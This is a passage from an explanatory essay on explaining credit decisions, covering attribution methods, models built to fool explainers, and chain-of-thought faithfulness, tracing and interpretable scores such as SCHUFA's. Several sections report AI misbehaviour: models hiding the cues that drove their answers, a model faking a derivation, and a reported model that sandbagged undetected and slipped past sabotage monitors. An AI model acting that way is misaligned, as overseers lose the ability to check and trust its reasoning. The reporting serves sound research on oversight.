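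Retraining can have this effect without any bad intent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are strongly correlated. For example, the number of overdue accounts and the amount owed on them record the same debts, and two equally accurate networks might each use a different one. A faithful ranking has to put the feature each network uses first, so the ranking changes when the bank replaces one network with the other. It can stay the same only if it doesn't order the two features.

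Bordt and colleagues also say that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision, so nobody can show that the bank's explanation is wrong. The loan network supports the first claim better than the second. Once the network, the reference and the question are fixed, the answer is fixed too, and an inspector can prove a false one wrong. The bank has freedom because it can choose the question after seeing the possible answers.

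### A model built to look harmless

A provider can also design the model to mislead an explanation method. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial mixtures of records, many of which don't resemble any real customer. Bordt and colleagues explain that the provider can change the model's behaviour on these mixtures without changing its decisions about real applicants.

Slack and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with models that follow two rules. The model applies a biased rule, for example one based on race, to records that look real, and a harmless rule to records that look like the explanation method's artificial mixtures. Every actual applicant gets the biased decision, but the explanation is based largely on the mixtures, so it attributes the decision to innocent features. The fake pictures of what a layer responds to relied on the same difference between ordinary inputs and the inputs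 that a method generates.

An inspector could still catch such a lender by changing only the applicant's race in a real application. The altered record would usually look as real as the original, so the biased rule would apply to both and the decision could change. A method that compares realistic records is therefore harder to fool than one that relies on impossible mixtures.

Gradients have a different weakness. The bank could make A's slope for card use exactly 0 by tuning the tiny wave added to the loan network's score. Her Shapley values and integrated gradients would hardly change, because the scores at both ends of the comparison would stay almost the same. Changes to the model far from A can also alter those two attributions without affecting her gradient. Agreement between methods with different weaknesses therefore gives some protection against crude manipulation, but not against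 manipulation designed to distort both.

### How many letters an auditor would need

Suppose a consumer organisation collects approved and refused applicants' letters to check whether the bank's explanations are true. It has the applications, decisions and explanations, but it cannot run the network. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many cases the organisation would need.

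In this analysis, a local explanation consists of a simple rule and the region around the applicant where the rule is supposed to match the model. A letter might claim, for instance, that the bank refuses everyone whose card use is above 90 per cent and whose credit history is equally short. The auditor can check this claim only against other applicants in that region. The explanation's local loss is the share of those applicants for whom the rule and the model disagree. The auditor wants to estimate how many of the bank's explanations have a loss above some tolerable level.

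If λ is the share of the population in the smallest region, the number of cases the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Under the lower bound, any auditing procedure with too few cases will fail at least a third of the time on some model and set of explanations, because the auditor cannot tell accurate explanations from inaccurate ones with so few cases in each region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe a procedure that succeeds with enough data, and the number of cases it needs grows at the same rate.

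If one customer in 1,000 falls in each region, an auditor with 10,000 letters has about ten people to test each claim on. That may be manageable for a lender whose model has a few inputs, but with more inputs the regions can become extremely small. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in a different class from the other two. Any linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or covers no more than 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, that is about one case in 1.2 billion, so even a bank with a hundred million customers would probably have nobody else in the region.

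Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that people who pool their letters cannot guarantee that a model's explanations are trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. This is clearest for complex data such as images. They accept that explanations which state a rule and its range can be auditable for tables with few columns. Their analysis does not cover SHAP, because a list of Shapley values does not specify which other applicants it applies to, and this makes it even harder to check from letters alone. An explanation that passes this test may still mislead, for example by leaving out the reason the applicant could most easily dispute.

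### Rules fixed in advance, queries and proofs

Fixing the method and its settings before anyone applies would stop the bank from choosing a convenient reference for each applicant. Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist helps to identify which settings to fix, but a bank could complete it truthfully after trying every alternative. The bank therefore still has to commit to its choices in advance, preferably by lodging them with a regulator.

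Bordt and colleagues doubt that this goes far enough, because nobody can say which network architecture or training data is the only reasonable choice. A bank could train ten equally accurate networks and keep the one whose explanations it likes best. Its letters would still describe the network that makes the decisions, as the Court of Justice requires. A fixed rule can also be a bad one, so the regulator would have to judge both whether the bank follows the rule and whether the rule serves applicants.

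Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor who can run the network does not need the bank's explanations, because she can test for discrimination directly with cases of her own choosing. That is a good argument about auditors, but A cannot query the network and still needs a short account of her refusal. The auditor could use the same access to check A's letter, provided that her queries reach the network that makes the real decisions and the bank cannot recognise them and answer differently.

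A solver can prove that certain entries guarantee A's refusal. The proof covers every possible record with those entries, so it can replace the thousands of similar applicants that the consumer organisation could not find. It is also the kind of regional guarantee that Günther and colleagues ask for. The solver needs the network's weights, so an outsider must either have access to them or trust whoever runs the solver.

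A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof might offer a way around that. It lets a company show that it carried out a stated calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. A bank could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its network and prove that both A's decision and her explanation came from that network by the agreed method. This would expose an invented explanation. But a model of the kind that Slack and colleagues built could pass the same check, because the agreed method really does produce misleading explanations when applied to that model.

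## Decisions made by language models

Suppose the bank gives A's credit file to a language model instead of the loan network, and the model writes "refuse". A language model is a neural network that reads text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and writes more text one token at a time. An analyst could still score the words in the file, or delete the line about card use and run the model again. A language model also allows two accounts of the decision that the loan network doesn't. It can write out reasons for its decision, and researchers can try to trace the calculation that led from her file to the word "refuse".

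### The reasons a model writes

Many language models write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the steps can affect the answer. This makes them better candidates for the model's reasons than an explanation generated after the decision. However, the model also does a long calculation for every token, none of which appears in the text.

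In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out what faithful reasoning would require. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, and the text must include every critical cause, though not every internal calculation. They would also like the reasoning to be sound, but accept that a faithful account of bad reasoning would include its mistakes.

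Researchers often treat a language model's written reasoning as an account of its calculation. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought. In 21.7 per cent, a method or a safety argument relied on this assumption. The same was true of 14 of 35 medical papers and 3 of 13 papers in law and finance.

### Planting a cue

Nobody has a list of a model's real reasons to compare with the written ones. Researchers therefore add a cause of their own and see whether the reasoning mentions it:

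1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as an expert's opinion.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer the cue suggests.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the cue.

The bank could add a sentence to A's file saying that the branch manager expects to refuse her. Suppose the model approves her without the sentence and refuses her with it, and its reasoning mentions only missed payments. The missed payments were in both versions of the file, so they can't by themselves explain the change in decision.

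Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in 2023. In one, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent across a set of tasks. The models' reasoning contained no mention of the pattern, even when it included a detailed argument for a wrong answer.

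In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length before answering, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude acknowledged the cue about 25 per cent of the time and R1 about 39 per cent.

Later measurements vary more. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with public weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, using six kinds of cue. The models switched to the suggested answer in more than 10,000 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue or only mentioned it. By that standard, the models acknowledged the cue in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used for each token explained little of the difference.

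The kind of cue mattered almost as much as the model:

| What the cue claimed | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 per cent |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 per cent |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9 per cent |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 per cent |
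| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4 per cent |

The sixth cue, reordering the options, produced too few switches to compare. If the pattern carries over to lending, a manager's opinion in the file could be less likely than a leaked instruction to appear in the model's reasons.

These percentages depend heavily on how acknowledgements are identified. When Young instead searched for key phrases and used a panel of three models to judge unclear cases, the overall rate rose to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for the professor's opinion rose from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent. The search counted a mention of the professor as an acknowledgement, which probably explains much of the gap. For DeepSeek-R1, Young's main method gave 74.8 per cent, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young suggests that his more explicit cues, a possible update to the model and a broader standard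 of acknowledgement all contributed. The two studies therefore don't show that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

It also matters which text A receives. Reasoning models usually write their working separately from the final answer. In a rougher test based on keywords, the working mentioned the cue in about 87.5 per cent of cases and the final answer in about 28.6 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the working anyway. Whatever the reason, a bank that sent A only the final answer could leave out the only sentence that mentioned the manager.

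### Whether an omission makes the reasons false

A reason can be true without being the only one. High card use, for example, was only one of the reasons the loan network refused A. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) similarly argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that tests with planted cues confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. No short text can include everything in a calculation spread across a whole network.

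Researchers ran the usual test on three small models, and it classed at least 80 per cent of cases as unfaithful for every model, task and cue. They then ran other tests on those cases. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It changed in over 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent in one setting. In another test, they adjusted a model's weights to erase the information in a single reasoning step. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer when erased.

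These results show that the text was connected with the answer, but not that it gave the right reasons. A model can invent steps that lead to a suggested answer, and deleting those steps may change the answer. Barez and colleagues describe such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, but an analysis of its internal calculation indicated that it had worked backwards from 4 to find a number that fit.

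Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains of thought for the same question and estimated the probability that at least one would mention the cue. When the cue was the professor's opinion, this probability reached nearly 90 per cent for one model with 16 attempts. They take the increase as a sign that the chains of thought are incomplete, because the cue is eventually mentioned when more text is sampled. Extra attempts made little difference for cues hidden in data tags or in a pattern of black squares.

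But an applicant gets only one explanation. If each explanation had a 10 per cent chance of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81 per cent, but nine in ten applicants would still receive an explanation that omitted it. The objection limits what an omission proves about the stated reasons, but it gives the applicant no way to learn about a cause those reasons omit. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

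A model's stated reasoning can also be unfaithful without a planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on ordinary test questions, for example when a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two opposite questions and argues differently for each. Models trained to reason at length did better but were not entirely faithful. A bank could check for this by asking its model "Should we approve this application?" and "Should we refuse it?" in separate runs.

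### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

OpenAI reported a related problem when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company uses other systems to monitor its models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and monitorability is how well this works. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, has more control over its chain of thought and includes incriminating information in it less often. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths".

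OpenAI says the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitors. It found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. These tests measure whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour, not how often Astra's reasoning names the real causes of its ordinary answers, so the results can't be compared with Young's percentages. But they show that a bank can't assume a check on one model's reasoning will hold for its successor.

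### Features as an inventory

The other kind of account comes from inside the model. Individual neurons are poor units for it, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations h as a combination of a few items from a long list of learned features:

a = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂a + b₂.

W₁ converts the layer's activations into feature activations a, and W₂ converts them back. Training adjusts both to minimise

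‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣaᵢ,

so that the reconstruction ĥ is close to the original while most features are 0 for any given token. A researcher then labels each feature, usually after looking at texts that activate it strongly.

The finished list covers the features of one layer and is the same for every applicant. Running the model on A's file shows which of these features are active for her but, like the display of her hidden activations in the loan network, does not show how they affected the decision.

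The labels can also be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition, where they could check every possible input. From example texts alone, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Features can also be narrower than a person would expect. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. A feature labelled "missed payments" could likewise respond to only some of the ways a credit file records them.

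### Tracing one output

An attribution graph connects active features to one output token, so its explanation is local to that output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that autoencoder features are hard to use in these graphs because each feature typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own non-linear function. Their alternative, the transcoder, approximates the computation between a layer's input and its output, so an analyst can trace one feature's effect on another without going through the neurons.

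Ameisen and colleagues built on this. A typical language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each token. The researchers' replacement model keeps the original attention layers but replaces the neuron layers with a set of features trained to imitate them.

On its own, the replacement model is too inaccurate to explain a particular output. The largest replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The researchers had excluded the easiest prompts by choosing only those that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. They therefore correct the replacement for each prompt they study, fixing its attention patterns at the original's values and adding error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed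 to reproduce. These corrections guarantee that the replacement matches the original exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models calculate the answer in the same way.

The graph's edges show how much each active feature adds to the input of another feature or to the output. If a is the activation of the source s, and w is its total weight on the target t along all direct paths, the edge is

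A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t).

With the attention patterns fixed, a feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges, before the feature applies its own threshold.

The loan network is readable without a replacement, but it shows how an error node works. Suppose an analyst's replacement has a feature for the combination of short history and high card use and another for missed payments, but has failed to learn one for recent inquiries. For applicant B, who uses a quarter of her credit limit, the graph would be:

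| Source | Activation for B | Weight | Edge to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history together with high card use | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Error node | | | 2.5 |
| Bias | | | −6 |
| **Score** | | | **0.5** |

Without the error node, the score would be −2, and the replacement would approve an applicant the network refused. The error node restores the correct total, but the analyst can't tell B what the 2.5 points were for.

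The graph for even a short prompt in a real language model can have millions of edges. Software removes the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20 per cent. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers therefore group related features by hand and draw a simpler diagram, so the explanation of the decision also depends on their judgement.

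### Checking the trace

A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test it by changing features in the original and checking whether the effects match the graph. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened those for "Texas" but had little effect on those for naming a capital, as the graph predicted. The graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed "Texas", so the explanation that the model first worked out the state is true but incomplete.

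When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path computed the last digit, 5, while others estimated the size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the final 6 of 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit was wrong. But according to Barez and colleagues, when the model was asked how it had added the numbers, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. This description does not reveal the separate paths.

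Some of these checks are stronger than others. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. However, some effects on features in early layers are bound to agree with the graph because of how the experiment works, so the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes the graph more likely to appear confirmed. Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching one of them off. Predictions were much less accurate many layers after the change.

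### How often a trace is informative

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are drawn from these successes, and even in these cases the findings cover only a small part of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues also scored how much of a graph the error nodes account for. In the 18-layer model, they could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to words in the prompt, a figure they give as representative. The rest began at error nodes. In one case, a prompt used scrambled words to request malicious software. Nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the model's refusal to its source.

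The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't show why the model moved information from one place to another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for text following "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. If a model made a lending decision by choosing between "(A) approve" and "(B) refuse", its graph might likewise not show why it chose that option.

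The graphs also normally show only active features, although a decision can depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognizing a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model invented an answer, the researchers had to find out why those features were inactive.

Each graph also explains a single token. If the model wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before "refuse", a graph for that word would treat the reasoning as part of the input. It might show that the word depended on a sentence about missed payments, but not why the model wrote that sentence.

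Anthropic released its tracing tools as open-source software in 2025, so other researchers have been able to examine these methods. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations, replicated and extended the work.

### Scores for one text and averages over many

An analyst could also use the methods that score inputs to score internal features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026) tested whether SHAP scores for a single sentence matched the effects of the features in that sentence better than scores averaged over many sentences did. They used GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for one of its layers.

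They trained two probes to tell from the features whether a film review was positive or negative, one linear and the other a small neural network. SHAP then divided each probe's output among the features. For 100 sentences, the researchers switched off the highest-scoring features one at a time and measured how much this changed GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful". The table gives the average rank correlation between the scores and these effects:

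| What the scores should predict | Linear probe: this sentence | Linear probe: average | Network probe: this sentence | Network probe: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect, all selected features | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Size of the effect, active features only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Effect including its direction, active features only | 0.14 | −0.31 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

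Across all features, scores for the individual sentence predicted the size of the effect of switching a feature off much better than average scores did. Many features with high average scores were inactive in a given sentence, so switching them off did nothing. Among active features, this advantage disappeared for the linear probe, and average scores predicted better for the network.

With only active features, the individual scores still predicted direction better than the averages did, on 88 of the 100 sentences for the linear probe and 92 for the network. But correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 are too weak for an analyst to rely on these scores to tell someone which way a feature had pushed a decision.

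Averaging causes some of the loss of direction. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation in a comparison group. If the researchers had averaged the scores over that same group, every result would have been exactly 0. They averaged over different sentences, so the sign of each average depended on how the two samples happened to differ. In a separate test on 116 features, the probe's weights, which are also the same for every sentence, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects, compared with −0.05 for the averaged scores. A single number for each feature can therefore contain information about direction that an average of signed SHAP scores loses.

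Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits whose effect they knew in advance. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that had not 79 per cent of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, it did so 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Scores like these might miss a reason that depends on missing information, such as when a lender refuses an applicant because her file lacks proof of income. The study covers one layer of one small model on one task. SHAP explained the probes, but the effects were measured in GPT-2 itself, which may account for some of the weak correlations.

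### What A could be told

If the model wrote that it refused A because of missed payments, the bank can truthfully tell her that the model wrote this. To say that missed payments were a reason for the refusal, the bank has to test the claim, for example by deleting them from her file and running the model again to see whether the decision changes. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the bank needs to run each version more than once. If the model refused her in 18 of 20 runs with the missed payments and 3 of 20 without them, the bank could give her both figures, and an inspector could repeat the test.

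The evidence for the reason then comes from the repeated runs, while the model's text only suggested what to test. The test can't show that the stated reasons are complete, because the bank can check whether the manager's comment, her name or her address affects the decision only if someone thinks to try it. A letter should therefore describe missed payments as one tested reason, unless the bank has also ruled out the likely alternatives.

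A trace supports a narrower statement, such as "features that respond to missed payments made the model more likely to write 'refuse', and suppressing them changed its answer". The claim about suppression requires an experiment on the original model. Running it requires the model's weights, so a bank that only rents access may have to rely on the provider. If Lindsey and colleagues' estimate held for credit files, about three in four attempts at tracing would give the bank nothing satisfactory to report.

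Few applicants could use such a statement, but an auditor could search the trace for causes that the written reasons omit. In the trigonometry example, the trace revealed that the model depended on the hint, although its derivation concealed this. Once an auditor suspects a sentence in A's file, she can delete it and rerun the model without access to the weights.

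## Models whose calculation is the explanation

If a language model refuses A, the bank has to run the model many times, or trace its internal calculation, to establish even one reason. The bank could avoid this by deciding with a model that people can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that organisations should use such models wherever a wrong decision can do serious harm, instead of building a second model to explain one that people can't read.

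### Rudin's argument

If a second model matched the original everywhere, the bank could use it to make the decisions and discard the original. If a simpler model agrees with the original for only 90 per cent of applicants, it is wrong about the original's decision for one in ten, and A cannot tell whether she is one of them.

An explanation based on a second model can be false even when that model closely matches the original's predictions. COMPAS is a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its predictions, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use no information about race beyond what age and criminal history reveal. If so, the explanation "predicted to reoffend because he is black" could match the predictions but misdescribe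 how COMPAS calculates them.

This reasoning is strongest against a surrogate for a whole model. A counterfactual explanation covers much less. "We would have approved you at an eighth of your card limit" is far shorter than the loan network, and running the network once on the changed input proves it. Rudin considers such counterfactuals insufficient, partly because judges and lenders often have to combine a model's output with facts the model lacks. For example, COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable model, they could see at once that this factor was missing.

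Long calculations also go wrong more often. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers about each person. If staff mistype 1 per cent of them, more than half of the questionnaires will contain at least one error.

### Accuracy, effort and profit

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models predict less well on structured data with meaningful features, the kind that lenders use. She reports that, once analysts have prepared the data properly, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do not perform significantly better than much simpler methods. In her project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed faults in the data that the team could then correct.

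Cynthia Rudin's best-known comparison is between the COMPAS risk score and a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two were about equally accurate. Neither is a neural network, so the result shows only that a long questionnaire like the one COMPAS uses can be unnecessary.

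An algorithm called CORELS found the three rules by solving

minimise (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ at 0.01, a rule stays only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is very hard in the worst case because there are so many possible lists, but CORELS did it for the Florida data in under a minute. Rudin accepts that readable models can take more computing and expert time, and that many organisations lack people who can build them, but she argues that a flawed model is worse when the stakes are high.

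She sees profit as the bigger obstacle, because a company can't easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy. She therefore discusses a ban on opaque models wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would make companies report how accurate readable models are on the same task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning (2019)* criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build a readable model.

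Rudin had not encountered a high-stakes problem that required a fully opaque model, but she acknowledged that one might exist. Her experience is much more relevant to credit scoring than to a language model reading a loan file.

### Sums of one-feature curves

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

A curve can be a table of steps, a smooth line or a small neural network that receives only one input. In each case, the bank can draw the curve and read off how many points an applicant's value added. The linear support vector classifier that could have replaced the bank's network is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

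The loan network's score cannot be written exactly as an additive model. In an additive model, changing a long credit history to a short one must add the same amount to the score regardless of the applicant's card use. In the loan network, this change adds 0 when the cards are unused and 4 when they are fully used. An exact version needs a joint term for the two inputs, 4 × ReLU(H + U − 1).

The network's decisions are another matter. The formula

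4H + 4U + 3D + 2.5I − 10

gives the same decision as the network for every possible applicant. When H + U is at least 1, the two scores are identical. When it is lower, the network's score can't exceed 3 + 2.5 − 6 = −0.5, and the formula's score is lower still, so both approve. A bank that only says yes or no could therefore switch to the formula without changing a single decision.

Whether a readable model is accurate enough depends on what the bank does with the output. The bank could not use the formula to set interest rates, because its default probabilities can be far from the network's. For an applicant with a long credit history and unused cards, but with missed payments and recent inquiries, the network gives a score of −0.5, a default probability of 38 per cent, while the formula gives −4.5, or about 1 per cent.

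If the bank did use the formula to decide, several earlier disputes about A's letter would disappear. Compared with F, whose inputs are all 0, her four entries add 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 points. Shapley values, integrated gradients and removing one entry at a time all give these numbers, because no points are shared between entries. Of the three two-reason letters, the one naming short history and card use would now have the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The points would still depend on the choice of reference. Compared with E, who has unused cards but is otherwise like A, card use still gets 4 points and everything else gets 0.

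An additive model's explanation is faithful by construction, but only to the sum the model computes. Two equally accurate additive models, like two neural networks, can rely on different members of a closely correlated pair of inputs, so an applicant could get different reasons depending on which model is used. A readable curve can also mislead people about the world. The formula for excess blood pressure was additive, and it subtracted points for age although age had nothing to do with the disease.

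Adding joint terms again raises the question of how to divide their points between the features, although the bank can report a pair of features as one reason. Hundreds of curves would also be too many to read. Rudin cites the old estimate that people can handle about seven items at once.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA now applies an additive score to most adults in Germany. On 17 March 2026 the credit agency replaced a method that used about 250 pieces of data with one that uses twelve criteria, according to a legal alert on Mondaq. The change followed the European rulings on automated credit scoring. SCHUFA says its older industry scores assigned each person to statistical groups of people with similar records. heise online's *NextGen Scoring* reported that the agency had used well over 50 different scores and planned to replace them with one.

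The new score runs from 100 to 999 points. Each criterion gives a number of points, and SCHUFA says that consumers can add them up and that companies see the same total. These are six of the twelve:

| Criterion | Fewest points | Most points | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100, just after settling one | 264, none recorded | Mondaq |
| Inquiries and transactions for current accounts and credit cards in the past year | 0, three or more | 117, none | SCHUFA |
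| Inquiries from outside banking in the past year | 0, four or more | 99, none or one | SCHUFA |
| Time at current address | 0, up to seven months | 94, 20 years or longer | SCHUFA |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0, under six months | 81, 15 years or more | SCHUFA |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0, under three months | 69, at least 20 years | SCHUFA |

SCHUFA calculates no score while a default is unsettled.

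The table is a global description, and a person's own twelve numbers are a local explanation of her score. She can check the explanation by adding the numbers. She can also check some of SCHUFA's more general statements. For example, the agency says it has halved the weight of inquiries, from 40 per cent in the current bank score to around 20 per cent. The two inquiry criteria together are worth up to 216 points, about 22 per cent of 999.

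People can argue about the criteria more easily when they can read the points. Someone who moves after 20 years at one address loses 94 points. This is almost as much as the effect of a default settled two years ago, which leaves a person with 152 points for that criterion, 112 fewer than someone with no default on record. SCHUFA's reason is that people who have lived somewhere only briefly are statistically more likely to get into payment difficulties. Germany's new scoring law bars address data, so a court may have to decide whether that includes the length of a stay.

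A young applicant can lose points on her SCHUFA score because of her age, even though the breakdown doesn't list age. SCHUFA says age is not a criterion, according to the consumer finance guide Biallo (2026), but nobody aged 22 has had a credit card for 15 years or a bank contract for 20.

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), from Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), reviews complaints from March to May 2026. A 22-year-old objected that the score treats the normal circumstances of his age as risks. Others lost points for switching to a cheaper provider or for moving. A man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts scored 695 out of 999. He could see from his breakdown where he lost the other 304 points, but not why those criteria should matter more than his savings.

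Many complaints came from people whose rating was good under the old system and suddenly worse under the new one, though their finances hadn't changed. Some who asked why received only general information. The new points alone can't explain the drop, because it came from changing the model. Explaining it would also require a breakdown of the old score.

One man found that his file had the wrong age for his address, but SCHUFA offered to correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of registration. The vzbv review describes striking individual cases, so it can't show how common these problems are.

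SCHUFA's account of its new score doesn't include a figure for how well the score predicts default. Without that figure for both the old and new scores, outsiders can't tell how cutting 250 pieces of data to twelve criteria affected the accuracy of the predictions.

### Deciding through named concepts

Additive curves need inputs that mean something individually, and the pixels of a scan or the words of a bank statement do not. A concept bottleneck model handles such inputs in two steps. A neural network converts the raw input x into a short list of named concepts c, and a simple formula turns the concepts into a decision y:

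x → c → y.

Training needs labels for the concepts as well as for the outcome. One part of the loss penalises wrong concept predictions, and the other penalises wrong decisions. If the step from concepts to decision is a weighted sum, each concept's contribution to the result can be calculated exactly.

A bank could train a network to read account statements and produce H, U, D and I, then put these into the loan formula. If the network wrongly found missed payments in A's statements, the caseworker could correct D and recalculate the score. The caseworker would not learn from the model why the network made that mistake, because the network is as opaque as any other.

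The concept names can also be misleading. Suppose an applicant has H and U at 1, no missed payments, and I at 0.7. Her correct score is 4 + 1.75 − 6 = −0.25, an approval. But suppose the network learned during training that people in her district default more often. It has no concept for the district, so it sets D to 0.2 for people there who have never missed a payment, and to 0 for such people elsewhere. A reviewer who rounds D to 0 or 1 would find it correct every time. But the extra 0.2 adds 0.6 points, which raises her score to 0.35, and the bank refuses her.

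The bank could truthfully report that the concept "missed payments" added 0.6, although she has missed none. Researchers call this concept leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes it as a failure of the label, because the name leaves out part of what the concept encodes, even though the number correctly predicts the effect of changing the concept.

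If the first step is trained only on concept labels, training no longer directly rewards leakage. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 would block this leak, but it would also discard real information. B uses a quarter of her limit, so her card use would round to 0. Her score would then fall from 0.5 to −0.5, and the bank would approve her instead of refusing her.

### Deciding by resemblance

Some decisions depend on features that are easier to point to than to name. Rudin shows a heat map for a photograph of a husky that looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The map shows which parts of the picture the network used as evidence, but not how it used them. A prototype network also shows which parts of training pictures they resemble.

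The network converts the image into a grid of activations and compares each position z with learned prototypes p. A common measure of similarity is

s = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)],

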